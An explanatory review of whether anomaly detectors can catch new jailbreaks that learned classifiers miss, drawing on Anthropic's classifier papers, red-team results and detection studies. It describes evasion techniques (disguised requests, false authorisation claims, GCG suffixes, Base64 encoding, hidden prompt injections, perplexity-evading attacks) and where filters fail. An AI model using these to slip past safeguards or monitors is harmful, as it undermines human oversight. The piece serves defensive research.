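# Whether anomaly detection can catch novel jailbreaks that learned filters miss

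## Jailbreaks, learned filters and anomaly detectors

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text in response to a request, or prompt. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon or writing malware. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to get that help anyway.

Jailbreaks differ in what they unlock. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work consistently on most of the harmful questions in a field. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two less serious kinds. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a minor one yields only an answer the company had blocked out of caution.

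### The defences a jailbreak must pass

One defence, refusal training, changes the model itself. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests on its own. The other is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads the traffic and blocks what it scores as harmful. Both are learned filters because developers fit them to labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests.

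A classifier can read the prompt, the answer, or both together. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another that saw only answers. Attackers got past it by hiding a request inside other material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham's team replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the prompt while the model is still writing. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. That is about half the rate per query, although two vulnerabilities is a small number to base a rate on.

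A prompt can get past a model's refusal training and still be caught by the classifier, so people can disagree about whether it counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of sensitive answers from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

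Developers add further layers behind these two. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, mentions tools that track a model's use after release. Anomaly detection could be another such layer.

### Signature detection and anomaly detection

The idea comes from intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that monitors machines and networks for signs of attack. One of its two main strategies, signature detection (also called misuse detection), compares activity with descriptions of known attacks. For example, a signature containing the attachment name "freepics.exe" will detect malware sent under that name but miss the same file renamed "freepics2.exe".

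Anomaly detection compares current activity with a profile of ordinary activity, so it doesn't need a description of the attack. The system builds the profile from days or weeks of recorded activity, such as how many e-mails a user sends, how often logins fail, and how much network capacity web browsing uses. It then raises an alarm when current activity departs far enough from the profile. New malware that floods the network with connections would trigger the alarm on the first day.

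Anomaly detection rests on an assumption that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987): exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns of use can reveal a break-in. The assumption can fail in two ways. A harmless maintenance job that moves huge files once a month will look like an attack if it did not run while the system was building its profile of normal use, and some attackers do nothing that looks unusual.

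Records of real AI misuse illustrate the latter worry. Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, studied chat histories and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports no sophisticated encoding or other extensive evasion. When a model refused, the hackers often got it to comply just by claiming to be authorised to do the work, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Security professionals truthfully make the same claim every day. The sample leans towards careless hackers, since it includes only those who left their files exposed, and more careful attackers may behave differently. Still, it shows that a prompt can succeed without looking unusual.

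Carried over to language models, the two strategies line up roughly as follows.

| | Built from | Raises an alarm when |
|---|---|---|
| Signature detection | Descriptions of known attacks | Activity matches a description |
| Learned filter | Labelled harmful and harmless requests | A request resembles the harmful examples |
| Anomaly detector | Ordinary traffic | A request departs from ordinary traffic |

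Learned filters, like signatures, depend on someone having already seen the attack or something like it. Both must also be updated as new attacks appear. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to target it. The new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

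But the match is loose, because a learned filter generalises beyond its training examples, whereas a signature covers only what it describes. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) measured this generalisation in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. In a held-out attack test, they then removed every example of one jailbreak strategy from the training data, retrained the classifier and tested it on that strategy. They did this for five strategies, and the classifier caught between 92% and 100% of the jailbreaks in each.

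Those figures probably overstate somewhat how well the filter handles new strategies. Three of the five strategies belong to one family, so close relatives of the held-out strategy stayed in the training data. The lowest figure, 92%, was for appeals to the model's ethics, which Hawkins and colleagues call the most distinct strategy in their collection. They also sorted unlabelled jailbreaks by strategy using a set of classifiers with accuracy somewhat above 80%, so some examples of a "held-out" strategy may have stayed in training under the wrong label. Even so, no list of exact signatures would perform nearly as well.

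Known attacks can also shape an anomaly detector, even if none appears in its training data, because designers tend to keep the measurements that separated those attacks from ordinary prompts. And a log of real traffic will usually contain some attacks that nobody noticed, so a detector trained on it will treat them as ordinary.

### Three senses of "novel"

A "novel" jailbreak can be one of three quite different things, and a detector that handles one may be useless against another.

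A novel jailbreak can be a new wording of a known strategy. The attacker keeps the same trick, such as asking the model to play a character who has no rules, but rewrites the text. This defeats a signature, but a learned filter usually still catches it, and developers can train the filter on reworded prompts. Hawkins and colleagues translated their prompts into Spanish and back, then swapped in synonyms, to give the classifier several phrasings of each. An anomaly detector has no particular advantage here, because a fluent paraphrase may look more ordinary than the original.

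A novel jailbreak can be a new strategy for getting the same forbidden help. Whether a learned filter catches it depends on the labels used to train the filter. Hawkins and colleagues trained theirs on examples of jailbreak strategies, so it is likely to miss a strategy unlike those examples. Anthropic's classifiers learn from written rules about harmful content, so they should work against an unfamiliar strategy as long as the harmful content is legible somewhere in the exchange. The attacks that beat Anthropic's earlier system disguised that content. Anomaly detection has its best chance against such attacks, because a prompt so heavily disguised will often look unusual.

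The disguise also makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the output, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. From the gap between those two figures, they conclude that attackers can probably find versions that reduce accuracy less. And if a new strategy reads like ordinary conversation, as a false claim of authorisation does, an anomaly detector has little that is unusual to detect.

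Finally, the novelty can lie in the kind of harm. A July 2026 post by Anthropic lists what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block, including ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. It also lists what falls outside their scope, such as fraud that involves no malware. Separate classifiers cover some of those topics. Where none does, a request can pass without any trick at all, since nothing in the filter's training marks it as harmful. (If the developer never trained the model to refuse it either, the request is not a jailbreak, and the gap is in the policy.)

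An anomaly detector might flag a request of this kind because its topic is rare, but it would flag a question about medieval salt taxes for the same reason. Such inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning that they are unlike the data developers fitted the detector to, but they are not necessarily harmful.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Learned filters and anomaly detectors produce the same kind of output. Each gives a prompt *x* a number, its score *s(x)*, and a higher score means more suspicion. Someone chooses a threshold *t*, and the detector raises an alarm whenever *s(x)* is greater than *t*. Two rates describe the result:

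- The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that score above *t*.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that score above *t*.

Lowering the threshold either raises the detection rate and the false positive rate or leaves them unchanged. Anthropic openly sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

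Suppose a team scores 10,000 harmless prompts and sets the detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. The detector will flag the 100 prompts that score above it, even if it assigns scores at random, because the team chose the threshold to produce that result. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore isn't evidence, on its own, that a detector is good. The team also needs to measure how many attacks it flags. Given 1,000 attacks, a random detector will flag about 10, while a good one might flag 900.

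Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds this way, tuning classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic in a trial run. Neither figure is strictly a false-positive rate, since a few of the conversations may have been flagged correctly.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual way to measure a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless request. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

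AUROC can mislead because it averages performance over all thresholds, including ones that flag too many harmless requests to be practical. Suppose one detector scores every attack above 90% of harmless requests and below the other 10%. Its AUROC is 0.90, but with the threshold at the 99th percentile of harmless requests, it catches no attacks. Suppose a second detector scores half of all attacks above every harmless request and scores the other half no differently from harmless requests. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it catches just over half the attacks at the same threshold, which makes it the better choice there. The detection rate at a stated, low false-positive rate is more informative than AUROC, but estimating how many alarms are real also requires the base rate, the share of all requests that are attacks.

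### Where a monitor can look

A monitor can watch a language model in four places:

- **The text of the prompt.** The monitor can act before the model has written anything.
- **The activations**, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. Reading them costs little, since the model has to compute them anyway.
- **The answer**, either alone or together with the prompt. A disguised request may become recognisable once the model starts to respond to it.
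- **Many requests together.** Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse after the fact. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, propose a statistical test for a stream of attack prompts, which raises an alarm when the stream fits none of the known sources of attacks. The test separates new attacks from old ones, so something else must first separate attacks from ordinary use.

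A method that reads a model's activations can be either a learned filter or an anomaly detector, depending on how it is trained. Cunningham and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on activations from labelled exchanges, which makes it a learned filter. An anomaly detector would learn only what activations look like in ordinary use.

A detector that runs behind a filter is useful only if it catches attacks the filter misses. Suppose a filter stops 950 of 1,000 jailbreaks. A detector that catches 800 of the 1,000 adds nothing but false alarms if all 800 are among the 950, while one that catches only 50 would stop every remaining attack if those were the 50 the filter missed. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes and their separate classifiers overlap only partly. The two seem to pick up different signals, and combining them can be more robust than using either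 alone. Both are learned filters, though, so it is still an open question whether anomaly detectors catch the attacks a filter misses without raising more false alarms than operators can tolerate.

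## Why filters trained on known attacks miss new ones

The more attacks a learned filter misses, the more an anomaly detector behind it could catch. A good filter stops nearly all attacks that resemble its training examples. Published estimates of the share of new attacks that get through range from almost none to about 90%, depending largely on how much the attacks differ from those the filter was trained on.

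### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which begins with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that divides a field into permitted and forbidden topics. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers on all these topics. To add variety, the team translates and paraphrases the examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them, sometimes several at once. It also has a model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The team then trains the classifiers on this material and a large pool of harmless text.

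A new rule therefore extends the filter to a new topic without the team having to collect real attacks. Disguises are harder to cover, since the team can include only the techniques it knows about and whatever a model can derive from them. The classifiers generally became more robust as the team trained them on more kinds of disguise. A narrower approach worked less well in early experiments. When the team fine-tuned a model to refuse attacks that had succeeded, the improvement didn't reliably carry over between settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

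### Testing the classifiers on new attacks

Sharma's team tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data. Some were entirely new, and others specifically targeted classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of the attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers in place. But all the attempts sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so they tested new ways of requesting content that the constitution already forbids.

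That robustness at first came with a very high refusal rate. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack from about 183 active red-teamers, none of whom found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But it also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The version in the held-out test raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000.

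The 2026 successor needs less compute. A linear probe scores the model's activations during every exchange and passes the most suspicious exchanges, roughly 5.5% of them, to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack this system and three others. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

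| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

One vulnerability is too few to show that the last system is the most robust. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and would reveal one or none by chance about one time in nine. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is less than half the first system's rate and much firmer evidence of progress. The comparison is still imperfect because Anthropic changed the questions and payments between tests.

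None of these figures is a miss rate, because red-teamers send many queries while developing one attack and the count leaves out attacks that worked on five questions or fewer. Participants in a bounty programme also find only the attacks they think of and have time to try. No participant found a jailbreak that made the third system answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though doing so took substantial effort and automated tools.

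Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, have much broader coverage. At launch, Anthropic reported that an external bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

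The broader coverage catches more harmless requests. Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and some of the triggers were correct. Still, the filter was clearly overcautious at launch. The question "What is protein?" triggered it, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

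Anthropic later rewrote the biology rules and retrained that classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology "fallbacks", in which the system hands a request to a less capable model, by about 85%. Anthropic reports fewer false positives for a later version, Fable 5.1, than Fable 5 had at launch, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the later version.

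### How a fixed filter ages

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a filter keeps working as ordinary users share new jailbreaks, whereas red-teaming tests a filter over weeks or months, usually against people paid to break it. The study's dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dating from February to December 2023.

Since AI companies keep their users' traffic private, the team had to reconstruct much of this history. It took 76 reusable jailbreaks from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, it drew ten at random, assuming that novices were more likely to pick jailbreaks with many votes and experienced users those gaining votes fastest. This produced about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks, and most of the rest came from online forums. The team added a different harmful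 question to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the questions.

The harmless queries came from WildChat. Among the chats that led a model to give toxic answers, the team found 54 more jailbreaks.

Piet's team trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data, then left it unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. That increase could matter a great deal to a company with millions of users, though the detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks.

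The decline was gradual, so the team tried a remedy that needed no new human labels. Each week, the current detector labelled all the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The team then added them to the training data, treating the labels as correct, and retrained the detector. Over the whole test period, this cut misses from about 4% to 0.3% at the same false-positive rate. Retraining with correct human labels for every prompt did no better.

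### Why self-labelling needs gradual change

A detector can improve by learning from its own answers. Suppose it knows jailbreak A. Jailbreak B is a variation on A, and C is a variation on B that has little in common with A. A fixed detector may catch B but miss C. A detector that retrains every week catches B and adds it to the training data as a jailbreak, so by the time C arrives, the detector has trained on an example that closely resembles it.

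If C arrives before B, the detector labels C harmless. Retraining then makes the detector worse, because the training data now contains a jailbreak labeled as an ordinary request.

Piet and colleagues found that the method was fragile even when change was gradual. They tried starting with one week of human labels instead of a month. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, the detector retrained weekly then missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when it used human labels throughout. With the same single week of labels, a detector retrained monthly missed 4.4%, almost exactly as many as one that was never retrained.

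Weaker detectors improved less when retrained on their own labels, and some got worse. One variant kept the language model fixed and trained only a final classification layer. At a 1% false-positive rate, it missed 3.6% of jailbreaks without retraining, 4.4% when retrained weekly on its own labels, and only 0.1% when retrained on human labels. The architecture could learn the new jailbreaks, but errors in its own labels prevented it from doing so.

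To test abrupt change, the team used two kinds of attack that were missing from its dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. In both, a program searches automatically for text that makes a model comply. The retrained detector caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. It did little better on prompts that actually drew a harmful answer, catching 14% and 10%. (Active Monitoring, a second method in the paper that judges a suspected jailbreak by its effect on a model, caught several times as many.)

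Those percentages come from a narrow sample, since the test's 2,800 prompts combined just 56 pieces of attack text with 50 harmful questions. The filter that failed also reads only the prompt, but Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that their answer classifier mitigates.

The encouraging result also has limits. The jailbreaks date from 2023, were written by people, and fit into a single message. All were meant to work with any harmful question, so the dataset excludes jailbreaks built for one purpose. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker who knew about it could deliberately look for an abrupt change.

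Repetition probably also lowers the retrained detector's measured miss rate. The 3,000 samples were drawn from 76 jailbreaks, so each jailbreak appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful question each time. After a jailbreak's first week, the detector may already have trained on it. The 0.3% miss rate therefore mostly reflects how well the detector recognises jailbreaks already in circulation, and its miss rate on jailbreaks it hasn't seen before could be much higher.

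### Holding out strategies and whole datasets

Leaving a whole category of attack out of training comes closer to testing a filter on a new attack. Hawkins and colleagues' BERT classifier missed 1.7% of jailbreaks when they split their prompts at random. Among the strategies they held out of training, it did worst on appeals to the model's ethics, missing 8%.

The 8% is a rough figure, since only ten of the jailbreaks with strategy labels were ethical appeals. The study covered only English prompts and excluded attacks made of seemingly random characters, which might have been harder to catch for a filter that had never seen any. The prompts for each held-out strategy came from the same collections as the training data, so they may have shared its format and style even when the trick was new.

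Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much that shared style matters. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Studies of such filters usually mix all the datasets and set some prompts aside for testing, so the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Fomin also trained on all but one dataset, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

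A filter can score well on a random split by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. One of the datasets consists of harmless company e-mails from Enron, and others contain only attacks. A filter that learns to recognise the format of an Enron e-mail classifies all of those prompts correctly without learning anything about attacks. Recognising that format doesn't help it classify prompts from a dataset it has never seen.

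Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. The probes' AUROC was 0.996 on random splits and 0.912 on held-out datasets, so the chance that they rate a random harmless prompt as more suspicious than a random attack rose from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11. Across four models, AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time, so recognising the source was possible. But this shortcut may not explain the whole drop. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, performance barely changed, and he doesn't claim that they caused the gap. Accuracy also fell on datasets containing both attacks and harmless prompts, where knowing the source isn't enough to classify a prompt. On one that was half attacks, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Some of that drop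 may be because the datasets define attacks differently. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap.

Much of the drop concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, often by hiding them in an e-mail or document that an AI agent reads for a user who may have no part in the attack. About half of the attacks in Fomin's collection are hidden instructions of this kind, and another fifth are attempts to extract a secret password. The overall AUROC is therefore a fairly poor measure of jailbreak detection, and the results by type of attack are more useful. The table gives them for the Llama probes on held-out datasets, at two thresholds.

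| | Flagged at the lower threshold | Flagged at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| Plain harmful requests | 69.7% | 64.7% |
| Instructions hidden in outside material | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Attacks through an agent's tools | 99.2% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 79.2% | 68.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 6.8% | 3.7% |

The near-perfect result for attacks through tools depends heavily on the model. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of one dataset of such attacks, but the probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

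For jailbreaks, the probes missed 29% at the lower threshold and 40% at the higher one. Even the higher threshold flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, dozens of times the rates in Anthropic's and Piet's tests, and raising it further would make the probes miss more attacks. Two ready-made filters from Meta caught fewer jailbreaks than these simple probes, although a production filter trained on many disguises should do better. PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks while flagging 0.4% of harmless prompts, and LlamaGuard caught 28.9% while flagging 3.0%.

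Fomin did not test adaptive attackers either. An unfamiliar dataset can contain familiar strategies, so his figures combine the effect of new attacks with that of new formats and writing styles. A real attack from an unfamiliar source could differ both in strategy and in format or style.

### The gap left for an anomaly detector

When people adapt jailbreaks gradually from earlier ones, an anomaly detector adds little to a filter that is retrained often. Even a perfect detector added to Piet's weekly retrained filter would stop only three more attacks in every 1,000, and 43% of the jailbreaks that filter missed failed to get a harmful answer anyway. An anomaly detector that flagged 1% of harmless prompts would raise about ten times as many false alarms as the filter does.

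Filters miss far more attacks when the attacks are abruptly new. The filter missed about nine in ten of the machine-generated prompts, and Fomin's probes missed three or four in ten jailbreaks from unfamiliar datasets. Production systems probably miss a smaller share, because they read answers as well as prompts and train on a wider range of attacks. But Anthropic publishes the vulnerabilities that testers find, not the share of real attacks that get through, and it can't measure that share directly because an attack that the filter misses raises no alarm.

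Once someone notices a new attack, developers can build a filter for it. Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique within three weeks of Fable 5's launch. Sharma and colleagues recommend monitoring for novel jailbreaks alongside their classifiers. Anthropic now keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to help it defend against new jailbreaks.

An anomaly detector could be useful without catching every use of a new jailbreak if it catches one early and a person recognises it. If it had a 10% chance of flagging each use, and those chances were independent, it would have about a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) of flagging at least one of 40 uses. But copies of a jailbreak share most of their text, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss the others too.

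## Scoring how unusual the text of a prompt is

The simplest anomaly detectors use only the text of the prompt. They turn the text into a number or a list of numbers and flag the prompt if the result is too far from those of ordinary prompts. Designs from 2023 measured how predictable the wording was. More recent ones mostly measure how close a prompt's meaning is to that of ordinary prompts.

Like network intrusion detectors, all of these methods can flag a harmless prompt because it is unusual, such as a question in a rare language, a block of code or an odd piece of fiction. They can also pass a harmful prompt because it is written in ordinary prose. A test can only measure these errors if it includes such prompts, and many published tests don't.

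### Perplexity filters

A language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts a text. For a prompt *x* made of *n* tokens,

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. If it gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

GCG attacks, which Piet's retrained filter mostly missed, are easy to catch this way. The search program adds a string of odd characters and word fragments that nobody would write, so the model predicts it badly. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) scored about 1,400 GCG prompts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. But 79 jailbreaks written by people scored about the same as regular text because they used ordinary language.

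Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Since the attacks were long, Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. Because it learned from labelled attacks, it was a learned filter rather than an anomaly detector. In testing it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Its published accuracy score implies no more than two or three false alarms among about 26,000 harmless prompts.

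Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set a perplexity threshold without using any jailbreaks. They took the highest perplexity in AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests, and flagged anything above it, so the filter passed every request on the list by design. It caught at least 99% of GCG prompts on the models they tested but also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions.

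Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short string of nonsense. If 80 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and the other 20 tokens have a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt's perplexity is only about 60. Jain's team therefore also scored prompts in windows of ten tokens and used the window with the highest perplexity. That version flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions.

The team then tested an adaptive attack, using a search program that optimized prompts for low perplexity as well as for making the model comply. The whole-prompt filter missed almost all of these attacks, but the windowed filter still caught at least two-thirds. The attacks also became less effective as the program gave more weight to low perplexity. Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter could be difficult to evade, but warned that better search programs might make it easier.

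*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack made of unreadable text and poorly against readable ones. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) gathered 1,012 machine-made attacks, many of them fluent, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexity. Across six models, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Matching the prompts on perplexity guaranteed that result, so the test doesn't measure how often fluent attacks would stand out in real traffic.

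Alshaalan and Rodrigues' own detector looks for a change partway through the prompt. At each token, it measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next and subtracts the model's typical uncertainty while reading the operator's fixed instructions. It adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. One surprising word raises the total briefly, but a long run of high uncertainty pushes it over the threshold.

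This detector's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.91, compared with 0.77 to 0.91 for the best windowed perplexity filters. On the Llama 2 7B model, the published figures imply that it caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. Those harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms. The method is designed to detect only machine-made text added to the end of a request, so it does not address the human-written jailbreaks that perplexity filters missed.

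### How Trust The Typical scores a prompt

In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compare the meaning of prompts instead of their wording. They argue that a jailbreak must depart from typical language to work, so a detector that models safe prompts well enough needs no examples of attacks. They fitted their detector, T3, to about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions for AI models, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.

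T3 uses three embedding models, which turn a text into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Around each safe prompt it draws a sphere just large enough to reach that prompt's *k* nearest safe neighbours. It draws another sphere around the new prompt, reaching the *k* nearest of the other prompts under test. It then records four things:

- whether the new prompt lies inside any safe prompt's sphere
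- how many safe prompts' spheres contain it, as a proportion
- what share of the safe prompts lie inside the new prompt's sphere
- whether any safe prompt lies inside it

Three embedding models with four measurements each give a list of twelve numbers, *T(y)*, for a prompt *y*. T3 learns which combinations are common among safe prompts, as a probability density *p*. Its anomaly score is

*s(y)* = σ( −log *p*(*T(y)*) )

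where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Ganguly's team built two versions. One models the safe combinations as a mixture of bell curves, and the other learns a boundary around them.

### How many attacks T3 catches

Ganguly and colleagues' main error measure is "FPR@95", which they define as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But their numbers fit the opposite definition, the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. In a test with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the published rate is 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but doesn't match any whole number out of 250. In another test, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, the rate is 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600 but doesn't match any whole number out of 1,500.

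The table below therefore treats the published rates as the share of harmful prompts missed at a 5% false-positive rate. PolyGuard and LlamaGuard are learned filters. The ranges cover the two versions of T3.

| Benchmark | T3's AUROC | Missed by T3 | Missed by PolyGuard | Missed by LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.96–0.97 | 15.8–17.3% | 66.5% | 75.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76–0.86 | 45.4–53.6% | 72.0% | 66.9% |
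| HarmBench | 0.76–0.81 | 58.5–67.0% | 64.5% | 36.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76–0.83 | 59.0–68.0% | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.61–0.73 | 78.5–87.6% | 72.7% | 93.7% |
| XSTest | 0.58–0.68 | 81.4–87.6% | 87.1% | 91.0% |

T3 did much better than both filters on AdvBench, and clearly better on JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. But it missed about half of JailbreakBench, at a false-positive rate a hundred times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system refuses. If the paper's own definition is right after all, the results are no more usable, because catching 95% of JailbreakBench would mean flagging about half of all safe prompts.

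PolyGuard is also at a disadvantage in this comparison. It normally judges a prompt and an answer together, so Ganguly's team paired every prompt with the same made-up refusal.

T3 did much better on some collections of abusive language. One version missed only 2.0% of OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts. The safe prompts in that test were instructions to an AI model, though, so T3 could do well partly by distinguishing social media posts from instructions. Such differences are easy to detect, as Fomin showed with his classifier for source datasets.

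Another problem is that two of T3's four measurements depend on which other prompts are in the test. When a benchmark supplies hundreds of similar harmful prompts, each has close neighbours among the others, so its sphere is small and contains few safe prompts. This makes the prompt look unusual. A new jailbreak that arrives alone in ordinary traffic would have a larger sphere and would probably look more normal.

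When Ganguly's team removed those two measurements from T3, the share of harmful prompts it missed rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35% on several tests of toxic and multilingual text. They interpret this as evidence that all four measurements are useful, but it also means that much of T3's accuracy comes from information a live system might not have.

### AdaptiveGuard and the energy score

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) use anomaly detection to decide when a learned filter needs more training. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service chatbot. In an early test, LlamaGuard caught 72 of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 12 after the team encoded them in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

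AdaptiveGuard is a version of GPT-2 that labels prompts safe or unsafe. The team trained it on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts from a dataset called Aegis, all under 100 characters long. For each prompt, the filter computes a raw score *f* for each label. The energy score combines the two:

*E(x)* = −log( exp *f*_safe(*x*) + exp *f*_unsafe(*x*) )

Energy is low when at least one label gets a high score, and higher when neither does. Scores of 5 and 0 give an energy of about −5, while two scores of 0 give about −0.7.

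The team trained AdaptiveGuard to give Aegis prompts an energy below one limit and 17,176 known jailbreaks an energy above another. It learned what to treat as unusual from known attacks, so it isn't a pure anomaly detector. Yang and colleagues don't say whether that training set included the kinds of jailbreak they later tested.

The energy score shapes the training, but a different measure raises the alarm because it worked better in tests. The Mahalanobis distance is a distance from an average that allows for how much the data normally vary in each direction. AdaptiveGuard takes a list of numbers, *h(x)*, from its own second-to-last layer and computes

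*d*_c(*x*) = √( (*h(x)* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h(x)* − μ_c) )

for each label *c*. Here μ_c is the average for training prompts with that label, and Σ describes how the training prompts vary. The alarm goes off if the prompt is far from both averages, so that even the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. (Detectors that read the activations of the protected model itself are a separate family.)

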